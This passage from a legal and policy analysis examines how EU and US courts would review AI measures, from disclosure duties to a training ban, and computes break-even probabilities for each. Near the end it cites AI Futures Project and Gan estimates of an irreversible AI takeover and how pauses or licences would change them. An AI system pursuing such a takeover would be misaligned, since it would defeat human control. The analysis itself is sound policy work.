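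Ebers argues against the AI Act that regulators should control risky applications and leave the underlying technology alone, and his argument also applies to AI rules modelled on REACH. REACH partly supports him, because the Commission authorises substances for particular uses and can restrict one use while allowing another. But companies must register a substance before they make it in quantity, whatever they plan to do with it, because legislators thought authorities needed to know about the substance itself before they could tell which uses were dangerous. The same reasoning applies to general-purpose models.

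The strongest reason not to copy the later stages of REACH unchanged is that restriction is slow. A five-year procedure that ended in November 2026 would have started a year before the release of ChatGPT. An authority would need an emergency power to restrict a model within days and assess it fully afterwards. It would also have to define the restriction by dangerous ability, so that a developer couldn't replace a withdrawn model with a near copy. REACH lets a member state take urgent provisional measures against a substance and requires the Commission to decide on them soon after. A similar power for AI would be easier to defend if it expired unless the authority produced the full assessment, since a company could otherwise lose its main product on the basis of a first impression.

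## How United States courts would review the same measures

United States law has no general requirement of proportionality. A developer challenging an American licence for AI training could not win just by showing that the burden outweighed the benefit, as Alpharma hoped to do. It would have to rely on a narrower rule in the statute behind the licence, the Constitution, or the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Some of these rules resemble suitability, necessity or balancing, but none covers every measure.

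How strictly courts review a measure depends largely on who adopted it. If Congress itself regulates an industry, judges uphold the law as long as it is a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, unless it limits a specially protected right such as free speech. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, so judges examine their rules more closely. States must also avoid burdening trade between states too heavily.

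### How judges review an agency's rule

Judges first decide whether the statute authorises the rule. For 40 years they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They still respect an agency's choice where Congress has clearly left the decision to the agency.

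The major questions doctrine makes this step harder for ambitious rules. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act to push electricity production away from coal. The Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make a decision of such economic and political importance. No federal statute expressly lets an agency license or ban the training of AI models. An agency that tried to do so under a general law would probably lose at this step, almost regardless of its evidence of danger.

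Even a disclosure duty can raise doubts about legal authority. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Critics doubted that a law about military supplies authorized this, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before any court had ruled.

Judges then ask whether the agency gave good reasons. In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the government had dropped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It doubted that automatic belts would help, since drivers could detach them, but it never considered requiring airbags alone. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary. An agency must examine the relevant data, explain how they led to its choice, and consider obvious alternatives. Unlike the necessity test, this review does not require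 the agency to choose the mildest alternative that works.

The third question concerns costs. In Michigan v. EPA (2015), the agency had decided to regulate mercury and other pollutants from power plants without considering the cost, which it later estimated at $9.6 billion a year. It valued the direct benefits it could express in money at $4 million to $6 million a year. The statute allowed regulation that was "appropriate and necessary", and five of the nine justices held that no regulation is appropriate if it does significantly more harm than good, though they did not require a formal calculation. Where Congress has told an agency to consider only health, as it did for national air quality standards, the agency may not consider costs.

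### The Benzene case: a significant risk first

Benzene is used in motor fuels and to make many chemicals, and heavy exposure can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had not found that exposure at the old limit had ever caused leukaemia. Its policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

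In Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new limit on workplace exposure to benzene. The statute allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, and Justice Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk. OSHA therefore first had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that it could reduce that risk. Without this requirement, it could impose enormous costs by regulating thousands of workplace substances for little benefit. EU judges had a similar worry in Alpharma when they ruled out measures based on conjecture.

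Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that if regularly breathing petrol vapour carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well call that significant. He added that the requirement of significant risk was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not need scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. It could also require medical tests for workers exposed to levels below the limit, to learn whether the limit was too high.

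Although the ruling has been influential, the five of nine justices who voted against the new limit did not agree on the reasons. Four of them, including Stevens, agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk. The fifth, Justice Rehnquist, objected that Congress had given OSHA too much lawmaking power. Only three held that OSHA had to show a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". Justice Powell, the fourth, wanted OSHA to show also that the costs were not "wholly disproportionate" to the benefits. That is close to the balancing step in EU law, but a year later the Court held in a case about cotton dust that this statute did not require a comparison of costs and benefits. The Benzene ruling also did not establish that 1 part per million was too strict, and OSHA adopted the same limit in 1987 after finding a significant risk.

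The EU's ban on bacitracin zinc would have been hard to defend under this test, since Sweden's own experts had called the data too scarce for a risk assessment. An AI agency working under a similar statute could not justify a rule by arguing that nobody had proved advanced models safe. It would have to show that a significant risk probably existed, which is easier than showing that a disaster would probably happen. The agency could think a catastrophe this year very unlikely and still find it more likely than not that the chance exceeded 1 in 1,000. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would support that finding for cyberattacks, but the agency would have much less evidence for human extinction.

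### Baltimore Gas: predictions at the frontiers of science

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, needed a common estimate of the harm from buried radioactive waste. In 1979 it told its licensing boards to assume that nothing would leak from a sealed repository. It predicted that the country would find a suitable site in a bed of salt, but admitted that water might get in after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and New York State challenged the assumption. They won in the appeal court because the boards could not consider the uncertainty when deciding on a particular plant.

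The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, Justice O'Connor (1983) gave three reasons. The assumption served a limited purpose and did not commit the country to any method of storage. The Commission had overstated other harms, for example by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the store closed. Finally, the Commission was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where judges must generally be "at [their] most deferential".

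The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken the more optimistic view of the danger, so the ruling does not favour precaution as such. An agency that declared advanced AI models safe enough could claim the same deference as one that declared them dangerous. The case differs from Benzene because OSHA had avoided the question of how large the risk was, while the Commission had answered it, published its doubts and explained why they did not change the result. Loper Bright probably does not affect this deference, because that ruling concerns the meaning of statutes, not scientific forecasts.

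### Corrosion Proof Fittings: the milder options

The closest American equivalent of the necessity test was in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which required the EPA to control unreasonable risks from chemicals "using the least burdensome requirements". Asbestos dust causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, and in 1989, after ten years of work and a review of more than 100 studies, the agency banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method, and cost between $450 million and $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. Regulators would not usually consider that excessive.

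Manufacturers sued in the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) wrote that the EPA had compared only two situations, a world without further rules under the Act and a world without asbestos. It had not worked out how many lives labels or tighter workplace controls would save, or at what cost. The Act listed the possible measures in order of burden, and the EPA had to consider each one, starting with the mildest. The EPA had also compared the ban with workplaces that did not use the best available controls, which made the ban look more effective than it was.

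Smith found other weaknesses in the EPA's case:

- Some parts of the ban cost far more than the average. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives, at $43 million to $76 million each.
- The agency had counted lives saved only until 2000, and then defended expensive parts of the ban by pointing to later lives it had not counted. Smith accepted that such benefits could decide a close case, but not that they could justify any cost.
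- The agency had declined to assess the dangers of substitutes, although some of them were known to cause cancer. It had also banned some products that had no substitute yet, hoping that companies would invent one.

The court overturned most of the ban. The Fifth Circuit (1992) left the EPA free to ban products that companies had already stopped making. According to Rothschild (2024), the agency never tried to prohibit another chemical under this power after the 1991 ruling, and people long regarded the Act as having no practical effect.

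Smith was right to criticize the comparison, since a ban's benefits should include only what it adds to the next milder measure. But he put the whole burden of proof on the agency. The EPA had to show that no milder measure would work as well, whereas in the Alpharma case the company had to show that one would. An agency that wanted to pause AI training under a similar statute would first have to estimate the effects of disclosure, safeguards, withdrawal and licensing. Nobody could estimate these with much confidence, so the least certain risks would be the hardest to regulate.

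Congress changed the chemicals law in 2016 and removed the words "least burdensome". The EPA must now ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, and considers costs, benefits and alternatives only when it chooses the measure. In 2024 it used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported. In the United States, a necessity test this strict applies only where Congress has written one into the statute.

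### Presidential orders on costs and benefits

The White House can stop an expensive rule before a judge sees it. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, agencies must compare the costs and benefits of important rules and consider alternatives. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the President's budget office, reviews the results. Companies cannot sue an agency for breaching the order, but the agency's analysis becomes part of the record, and companies can use mistakes in it to argue that the rule is arbitrary.

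Circular A-4 is the budget office's guide to these calculations. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, but on 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to bring back the 2003 version. One difference is the discount rate, which reduces the value of benefits that arrive later. The 2003 version asks agencies to show results at 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 version used 2%. A benefit 30 years away keeps about 55% of its value at 2%, 41% at 3% and 13% at 7%. The older guide therefore makes it harder to justify a costly AI rule by the disasters it might prevent decades from now.

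When nobody can quantify a danger, the 2003 guide advises agencies to work out how large the unmeasured benefit would have to be for the rule to break even, which is the reasoning behind the break-even probability. The same January 2025 order also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. It exempts rules on national security, so an administration that wanted to regulate AI would have a reason to present the danger as military.

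### Free speech

The First Amendment to the Constitution protects people from laws that force them to speak as well as from censorship, and this covers companies. Judges apply one of three standards to a disclosure duty, depending on what the company must say:

1. If a company must state plain, uncontroversial facts about its own product, the duty only has to be reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. This comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising.
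2. For other limits on commercial speech, the government needs a substantial aim. The rule must directly advance that aim and go no further than necessary. This test resembles the first two steps of proportionality.
3. If the law forces a company to express opinions on a disputed subject, the government usually has to show that it chose the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. Few laws survive this.

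A duty to report training compute would probably fall under the first standard. A duty to publish the company's own view of whether its model could cause a catastrophe is more vulnerable to challenge, because that is a contested judgement. In 2024 the federal appeal court for the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the judges thought it demanded opinions on controversial matters. An AI regulator could reduce the legal risk by asking for test results and procedures, and by collecting sensitive assessments confidentially.

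Limits on publishing a model could be challenged as limits on speech. American appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But code also makes machines do things, and judges have allowed restrictions that target this function if they serve an important purpose and do not limit speech much more than necessary. A model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an expression of ideas, so the case for treating them as speech is weaker than it is for ordinary code. The Supreme Court has not decided whether parameters are protected speech. A rule requiring government approval before anyone published parameters would be more likely to be struck down than a penalty after publication, because judges are especially hostile to censorship in advance.

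### State laws on advanced models

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so states have acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety plans and summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also adopted a law on frontier AI.

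California and New York do not require a licence for training, so their laws belong near the mild end of the six measures. But the companies they cover operate nationally, so opponents can argue that one state is setting rules for the whole country. When a state law treats local and outside companies alike, judges strike it down under Pike v. Bruce Church (1970) only if its burden on trade between states is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They also consider whether a law with less effect on that trade would serve the local interest equally well. The test therefore combines balancing with a version of necessity, and it is the closest general American rule to the EU's test.

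Judges rarely strike down a state law because its burden on interstate commerce outweighs its local benefits. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. Several justices doubted that judges could weigh money against moral concerns. A state reporting duty for AI developers should therefore survive. A single state's ban on training would be much more vulnerable, because developers could train in the next state and the local benefit would be small. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly for burdening interstate commerce.

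xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought the main test of an AI disclosure duty. It concerns a separate Californian law, AB 2013, under which developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a summary of their training data. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the trial court's description of the duty, a "high-level summary" that covers twelve listed topics. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), xAI relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Its complaint is that the state is forcing it to speak, taking its trade secrets and enforcing a vague law.

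PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that on 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, argued in a brief supporting the decision that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products, as its *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes.

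At the hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and mentioned their recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November. A win for California would make a duty to disclose facts fairly safe in the states the Ninth Circuit covers, but it would be less informative about duties to publish an opinion on catastrophic risk.

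### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) concerns government purchasing, not public safety, but it is relevant here because the statutes involved refer to "less intrusive measures". Anthropic refused to let the department use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. In late February and early March 2026, the government designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes.

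In March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) provisionally blocked the measures. Judge Rita Lin found that the department had ignored safeguards required by Congress, including the duty to consider less intrusive measures. On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Days before the designation, the Secretary of War had suggested using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Lin held that the designation was arbitrary and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

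On 25 September the federal appeal court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government by two votes to one under the other statute. That statute covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, whereas the first covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even without bad intent. The majority also thought the department could reasonably fear a defence system that would "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. It disagreed with Lin about the motive and attributed the exclusion to the failed contract negotiations.

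Under this statute, the Secretary could act only if less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Anthropic argued that he could have ended its contracts without labeling it a security threat. The majority replied that ending the contracts for the same stated reasons would have harmed Anthropic's reputation just as much. It also accepted that the department could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay, cost and uncertainty of reviewing each system that used Claude.

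This is far more lenient than Corrosion Proof Fittings, where the EPA had to calculate the effects of every intermediate option. One reason is that "reasonably available" lets an authority reject an alternative for being slow or expensive. Another is that judges usually defer to the government on national security. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which makes its claim of urgency less convincing. Alpharma made a similar complaint about the EU's transition period.

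Judge Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop hostile or deceptive conduct, and warned that the government could now threaten any contractor that insisted on lawful restrictions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

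### Where each of the six measures is exposed

The table assumes that a federal agency adopts the measure under a statute that does not mention AI training.

| Measure | First test | Greatest weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Free speech, if the statute allows the agency to collect information | Questions that call for an opinion or expose trade secrets |
| Mandatory evaluations and safeguards | Whether the statute covers AI models | Explaining why unreliable tests are worth their cost |
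| Restriction or withdrawal | Whether the model fits the statute's definition of a dangerous product | Ignoring milder measures, or giving the company no chance to respond |
| Licence before training | Major questions doctrine | No clear authorisation from Congress |
| One-year pause | Major questions doctrine | The same, and then the reasons for stopping developers with good safety evidence |
| Indefinite ban | Major questions doctrine | The same, and then the failure to weigh the costs and the milder options |

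A restriction on one model would be the easiest of the stronger measures to defend, because the agency could rely on test results for an existing product. Requirements for evaluations and safeguards would affect more companies, but if the agency published the limits of its tests, judges would probably treat its choice of tests as a scientific judgement and defer to it, as the Supreme Court did in Baltimore Gas.

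Congress could remove the main obstacle to a licence, pause or ban by expressly authorising it or enacting it directly. Developers could then argue that the measure violated their freedom of speech, but judges might well treat a training run as conduct rather than speech. Developers could also argue that the measure took their property without the payment the Fifth Amendment requires, but regulation seldom counts as a taking if data centres still have other profitable uses. If those arguments failed, a court would ask only whether Congress had acted rationally, not whether a licence would have protected people as well as a ban. American judges might therefore resist an indefinite ban less than EU judges would if Congress wrote it into law, but much more if an agency imposed it without Congress's authorisation.

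## Judging six AI measures, from disclosure to a training ban

A legislature choosing among the six measures would have to judge them all by the same test and with the same assumptions. Nobody has measured what a law on advanced AI costs or how much risk it removes, so the comparison below starts from invented figures and replaces them with published ones where they exist.

Suppose an EU legislature fears two disasters. In the smaller one, somebody uses an AI model to start an epidemic that kills a million people. This kind of risk would probably meet the legal bar. In the larger one, everyone dies. The evidence for extinction probably doesn't meet the bar by itself, but the comparison includes extinction because much of the argument for a ban depends on it. The legislature counts only the EU's population of about 450 million. At €4 million per death, the losses are €4 trillion for the epidemic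 and €1,800 trillion for extinction.

### What each measure needs to pay for itself

The table gives each measure's break-even probability, the yearly chance of disaster above which its expected benefit is larger than its cost. The costs include lost business as well as paperwork. The share of risk each measure removes is a total, so the licence's 20% includes what safeguards alone would have removed.

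| Measure | Cost a year | Risk removed | Break-even, a million deaths | Break-even, EU population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | €10 million | 1% | 0.025% | 0.00006% |
| Mandatory evaluations and safeguards | €1 billion | 10% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| Restriction or withdrawal | €5 billion | 15% | 0.83% | 0.002% |
| Licence before training | €10 billion | 20% | 1.25% | 0.003% |
| One-year pause | €200 billion | 30% | 17% | 0.04% |
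| Indefinite ban | €1 trillion | 50% | 50% | 0.11% |

The loss from extinction is 450 times the loss from the epidemic, so every break-even probability is 450 times lower. A ban would break even at a 50% annual chance of the epidemic, or at about a 1 in 900 annual chance of extinction.

The yearly figures make the pause look better than it is. If developers started the same training runs twelve months later with no better safeguards, the pause would only have postponed most of the risk. The 30% figure therefore depends on researchers learning something useful during the year.

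### Comparing each measure with the next milder one

The break-even probabilities above compare each measure with doing nothing. A company challenging a pause would instead compare it with a licence, and ask what the pause would achieve for the extra €190 billion.

| Step | Extra cost | Extra risk removed | Probability needed, a million deaths | Probability needed, EU population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
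| Nothing to disclosure | €10 million | 1 point | 0.025% | 0.00006% |
| Disclosure to evaluations and safeguards | €990 million | 9 points | 0.28% | 0.0006% |
| Safeguards to restriction | €4 billion | 5 points | 2% | 0.004% |
| Restriction to licence | €5 billion | 5 points | 2.5% | 0.006% |
| Licence to pause | €190 billion | 10 points | 47.5% | 0.11% |
| Pause to ban | €800 billion | 20 points | 100% | 0.22% |

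For the smaller disaster, moving from a pause to a ban would be worth its cost only if the epidemic were certain to happen every year. Moving from a licence to a pause would be worth its cost only if the annual chance of the epidemic were nearly 50%. Even if the legislature were willing to spend €4 to avoid €1 of expected loss, the ratio that Novelli and colleagues' approach would suggest, that chance would still have to be about 12% to justify the pause.

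Restriction looks weaker in this table than it would in practice. The Commission would restrict one model after an evaluation had found a serious problem, and that model's chance of causing a disaster could be far higher than the industry average. The costs also arise mainly when the Commission uses the power. Some forecasters in a Forecasting Research Institute survey named Article 93 of the AI Act as the earliest plausible trigger for restricting a model, while others expected voluntary restraint by companies to replace state action. If the second group is right, the power removes less risk but also costs less.

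The result of the necessity step also depends on the chosen level of protection. If the legislature wanted to remove a tenth of the risk, safeguards would be enough and every heavier measure would be unnecessary. If it wanted to remove a quarter, the licence would fall short and the pause would be the mildest measure that worked. The pause would then pass the necessity step, and the objection about the extra €190 billion would move to the balancing step.

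The gap between the licence and the pause is also wide because the list has nothing between them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes two measures that would fit there:

- Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, with the results published. Publication discourages them from passing off ordinary development as safety work, because their competitors would get the benefit.
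- Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with their AI research.

Both would slow development while companies kept earning money from existing models. Suppose one of them removed 25% of the risk for €50 billion. Moving to it from a licence would be justified only if the yearly chance of the epidemic were at least 20%. Going further, to the pause, would then require a chance of at least 75%, up from 47.5% without this option. A legislature that left out such options would make the pause look easier to justify than it is.

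### Where the weight formula disagrees

Both disasters score 4, the highest severity rating in the weight formula. The table uses the most severe rating each measure received for business, research or property. A result above 1 favours the measure, and a result of exactly 1 leaves the choice to the legislature.

| Measure | Interference | Plausible evidence (1/2) | Weak evidence (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
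| Disclosure duty | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mandatory evaluations and safeguards | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Restriction or withdrawal | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Licence before training | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| One-year pause | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Indefinite ban | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

For the epidemic, where the evidence is plausible, the two methods mostly agree. Both favour disclosure and reject a pause or ban. They differ over the three measures in the middle, which the formula scores equally at 1 even though a licence costs ten times as much as safeguards. The formula has only three grades of interference, so a judge who relied on it alone would have no reason to prefer the cheaper measure.

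The formula and the break-even method give sharply different results for extinction. Because the evidence is weak, the formula rejects even safeguards, while the break-even method favours them at a yearly probability of 1 in 180,000. The formula is too harsh here, because largely the same safeguards would protect against epidemics and cyberattacks, and those harms could justify them without any mention of extinction. The break-even method is too generous, because it would let a legislature rely on a harm that judges might dismiss as conjecture. A pause or ban could reach a tie under the formula only if the evidence became reliable.

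### What the published estimates would justify

Published estimates cover different periods, so they must first be converted to yearly figures. A 10% chance spread evenly over 75 years is about 0.14% a year, while the same chance spread over a decade is about 1% a year.

For the smaller disaster, the low estimate is the Forecasting Research Institute's slow-progress forecast of about 1 in 2,400 a year. That forecast is for the death of a tenth of humanity, so a disaster that kills a million people must be at least as likely. The middle estimate comes from *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which models an AI system that raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. In this model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to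 1%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, close to the million assumed here. The high estimate is the Delphi study's figure of more than 10% in five years. It overstates the danger somewhat, because it also counts disasters that kill fewer people but cost over $100 billion.

The low estimate for extinction is 1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats that figure as consistent with the views of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who doubts the warnings, and places it at the bottom of the range among experts. The middle estimate is the 10% median from AI Impacts' survey, and the high one is Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. AI Impacts asked about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so treating its 10% as the chance that everyone dies overstates the loss. The table spreads the 1% and the median, which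 have no end date, over 75 years.

| Disaster | Estimate | Yearly probability | Heaviest measure that beats doing nothing | Heaviest measure that beats the next milder one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million deaths | Low | 0.04% | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| A million deaths | Middle | 0.85% | Restriction | Safeguards |
| A million deaths | High | 2.1% | Licence | Restriction |
| Extinction | Low | 0.013% | Licence | Licence |
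| Extinction | Middle | 0.14% | Ban | Pause |
| Extinction | High | 1% | Ban | Ban |

In three of the six rows, comparing a measure with doing nothing would lead the legislature to choose a heavier measure than it should.

The extinction rows also depend heavily on which survey figure the legislature uses. If the risk is spread over 75 years, the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey would support a licence, the newer 10% median would support a pause, and the 18.3% mean reported in Portfolio would support a ban. The 75-year period is an assumption too. Over 150 years, the 10% median would support only a licence, and over 25 years it would support a ban.

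Disasters between the two sizes give less extreme results. *AI and the future of national security*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey in which 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2050. A 5% chance by 2050 is about 0.2% a year, which would easily justify safeguards and just barely justify restriction, but would not justify a licence.

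The highest published estimate is the AI Futures Project's worked example, which gives a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover within 18 months, or about 60% a year. That is enough to justify a pause even under the smaller loss. But the 18 months begin only when AI has fully automated software engineering, so the 60% would be misleading for any year before then. Gan also puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three of the 18 months.

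### Replacing the assumed effects

Published figures are available for some of the effects and costs, though none of them measures an actual law.

Safeguards have the best evidence. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The study's summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that this estimate rose to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if governments required developers to keep model parameters private and prevent users from getting past safeguards, and required DNA suppliers to screen customers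 and orders.

Those rules together removed 68% of the risk, far more than the 10% assumed for safeguards. If 100,000 deaths are valued at €400 billion, the rules would be worth about €3.4 billion a year. With the assumed 10%, the benefit would be €0.5 billion, half the cost of the measure. Part of the 68% comes from screening by DNA suppliers, which is not a rule on AI, so AI safeguards alone would probably remove between 10% and 68% of the risk.

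The study also shows how quickly such estimates can become outdated. The median expert thought the chance of an epidemic would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A legislature that used the 0.3% estimate would be relying on experts who had underestimated what models could already do.

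The cost of safeguards is less certain. The public share is small, with the Institute for Progress recommending at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models. Companies' costs could be much larger, since OpenAI's monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it covers. If the total were €5 billion, safeguards that removed 10% of the risk would be worth their cost only if the yearly chance of the epidemic were at least 1.25%, up from 0.25%.

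The closest published figure for a licence is the AI Futures Project's judgement that a cap on each company's risk, enforced by outside assessors, would cut the chance of takeover from 75% to about 40%. That is a 47% reduction in risk, compared with the 20% assumed in the comparison. Gan calculates that a pause that stopped capability research for a year at the start of the dangerous period, and moved the freed computing power to safety research, would cut the chance to between 15% and 20%, a reduction of 73% to 80%. If costs stay the same, the step from licence to pause would then need a yearly probability of 14% to 18% for the epidemic and 0.03% to 0.04% for extinction. The pause would easily pass on the middle extinction estimate but would still fail on every epidemic estimate in the table.

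Gan used the AI Futures Project's 40% to calculate how productive safety research is, so his result for the pause is not independent support. The result also depends heavily on timing. In his scenario, with safety research at its usual level, the existing model is so dangerous by about month 16 of the 18 that each further month of pause adds more danger than it removes. A legislature that waited for unmistakable warning signs could therefore pause too late.

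Slowing development can also increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. Gan finds that a rule reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for longer. Across ten versions of his assumptions in which the research does help, the rule lowers the chance by 15 to 71 points. The AI Futures Project itself regards a complete pause as a temporary measure until better rules are ready.

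Gan's figures for customers' losses, 4.1% to 13% of the value of AI services over five years, are for a different policy, in which a company puts all its computing power into safety research before it resumes development. The assumed €200 billion cost of a pause would fall within that range if those services were worth between €1.5 trillion and €4.9 trillion over the period. If a pause also delayed treatments that would have saved 50,000 lives, its cost would double to €400 billion, and moving from a licence to a pause would be justified only if the chance of the epidemic were at least 97.5%.

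All of these effects depend on the rule reaching the developers. A disclosure duty, safeguards and restriction can apply to anyone who sells in the EU, but a licence, pause or ban on training in the EU applies only to those who train there. If a licence covered only a tenth of the intended training runs and cost as much as before, it would remove half a point more risk than restriction, instead of five points more. Moving from restriction to a licence would then be justified only if the yearly chance of the epidemic were at least 25%, up from 2.5%. The legislature could avoid much of this problem by requiring a licence for any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it.

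### Which measures hold up

At a yearly probability of 1%, the disaster would have to kill the following numbers of people before each step was worth its extra cost:

| Step up to | Deaths needed |
|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | 25,000 |
| Mandatory evaluations and safeguards | 275,000 |
| Restriction or withdrawal | 2 million |
| Licence before training | 2.5 million |
| One-year pause | 47.5 million |
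| Indefinite ban | 100 million |

Disclosure is the only measure that passes under every estimate on the original assumptions, and the weight formula never rejects it. It passes only narrowly under the low epidemic estimate, where it would fail if it removed 0.5% of the risk instead of 1%. Safeguards fail only under that estimate, and would narrowly pass if they removed 68% of the risk at the assumed cost.

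For the epidemic, restriction passes only on the high estimate. The licence fails on all three, though it comes close to passing, and it would pass if outside assessors could make it as effective as the AI Futures Project hopes. For extinction, both measures pass on all three estimates.

The pause and the ban can be proportionate only if extinction is counted, or at least a disaster with tens of millions of deaths. Even then, the pause fails under the low estimate and the ban passes only under the high one. A legislature that accepted extinction as more than conjecture would still have to defend its choice of survey, average and time period, because changing any of them could change the result.

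*The Economics of p(doom)* gives more support to spending on safety research than to a ban. It concludes that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption each year even if the risk is only 1%. Household spending is roughly half of the EU's output, so 10% of it would be about €900 billion a year, close to the assumed cost of a ban. But the calculation assumes that the money removes the danger and people still get AI's benefits, while the ban removes half of the danger and gives up many of the benefits.

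John McGinnis, a legal scholar, argues on cost-benefit grounds that there is an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because regulation would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) replies that Cass Sunstein, whose work critics of precaution often cite, asks regulators facing a possible catastrophe only to choose the least costly means to their aim, and accepts a large margin of safety. McGinnis's objection is strong against a pause or a ban, where lost progress is most of the cost, but weak against a disclosure duty that costs €10 million. Sunstein's rule helps a legislature choose between measures once it has an aim, but would not stop it from choosing an aim that only a ban could achieve.

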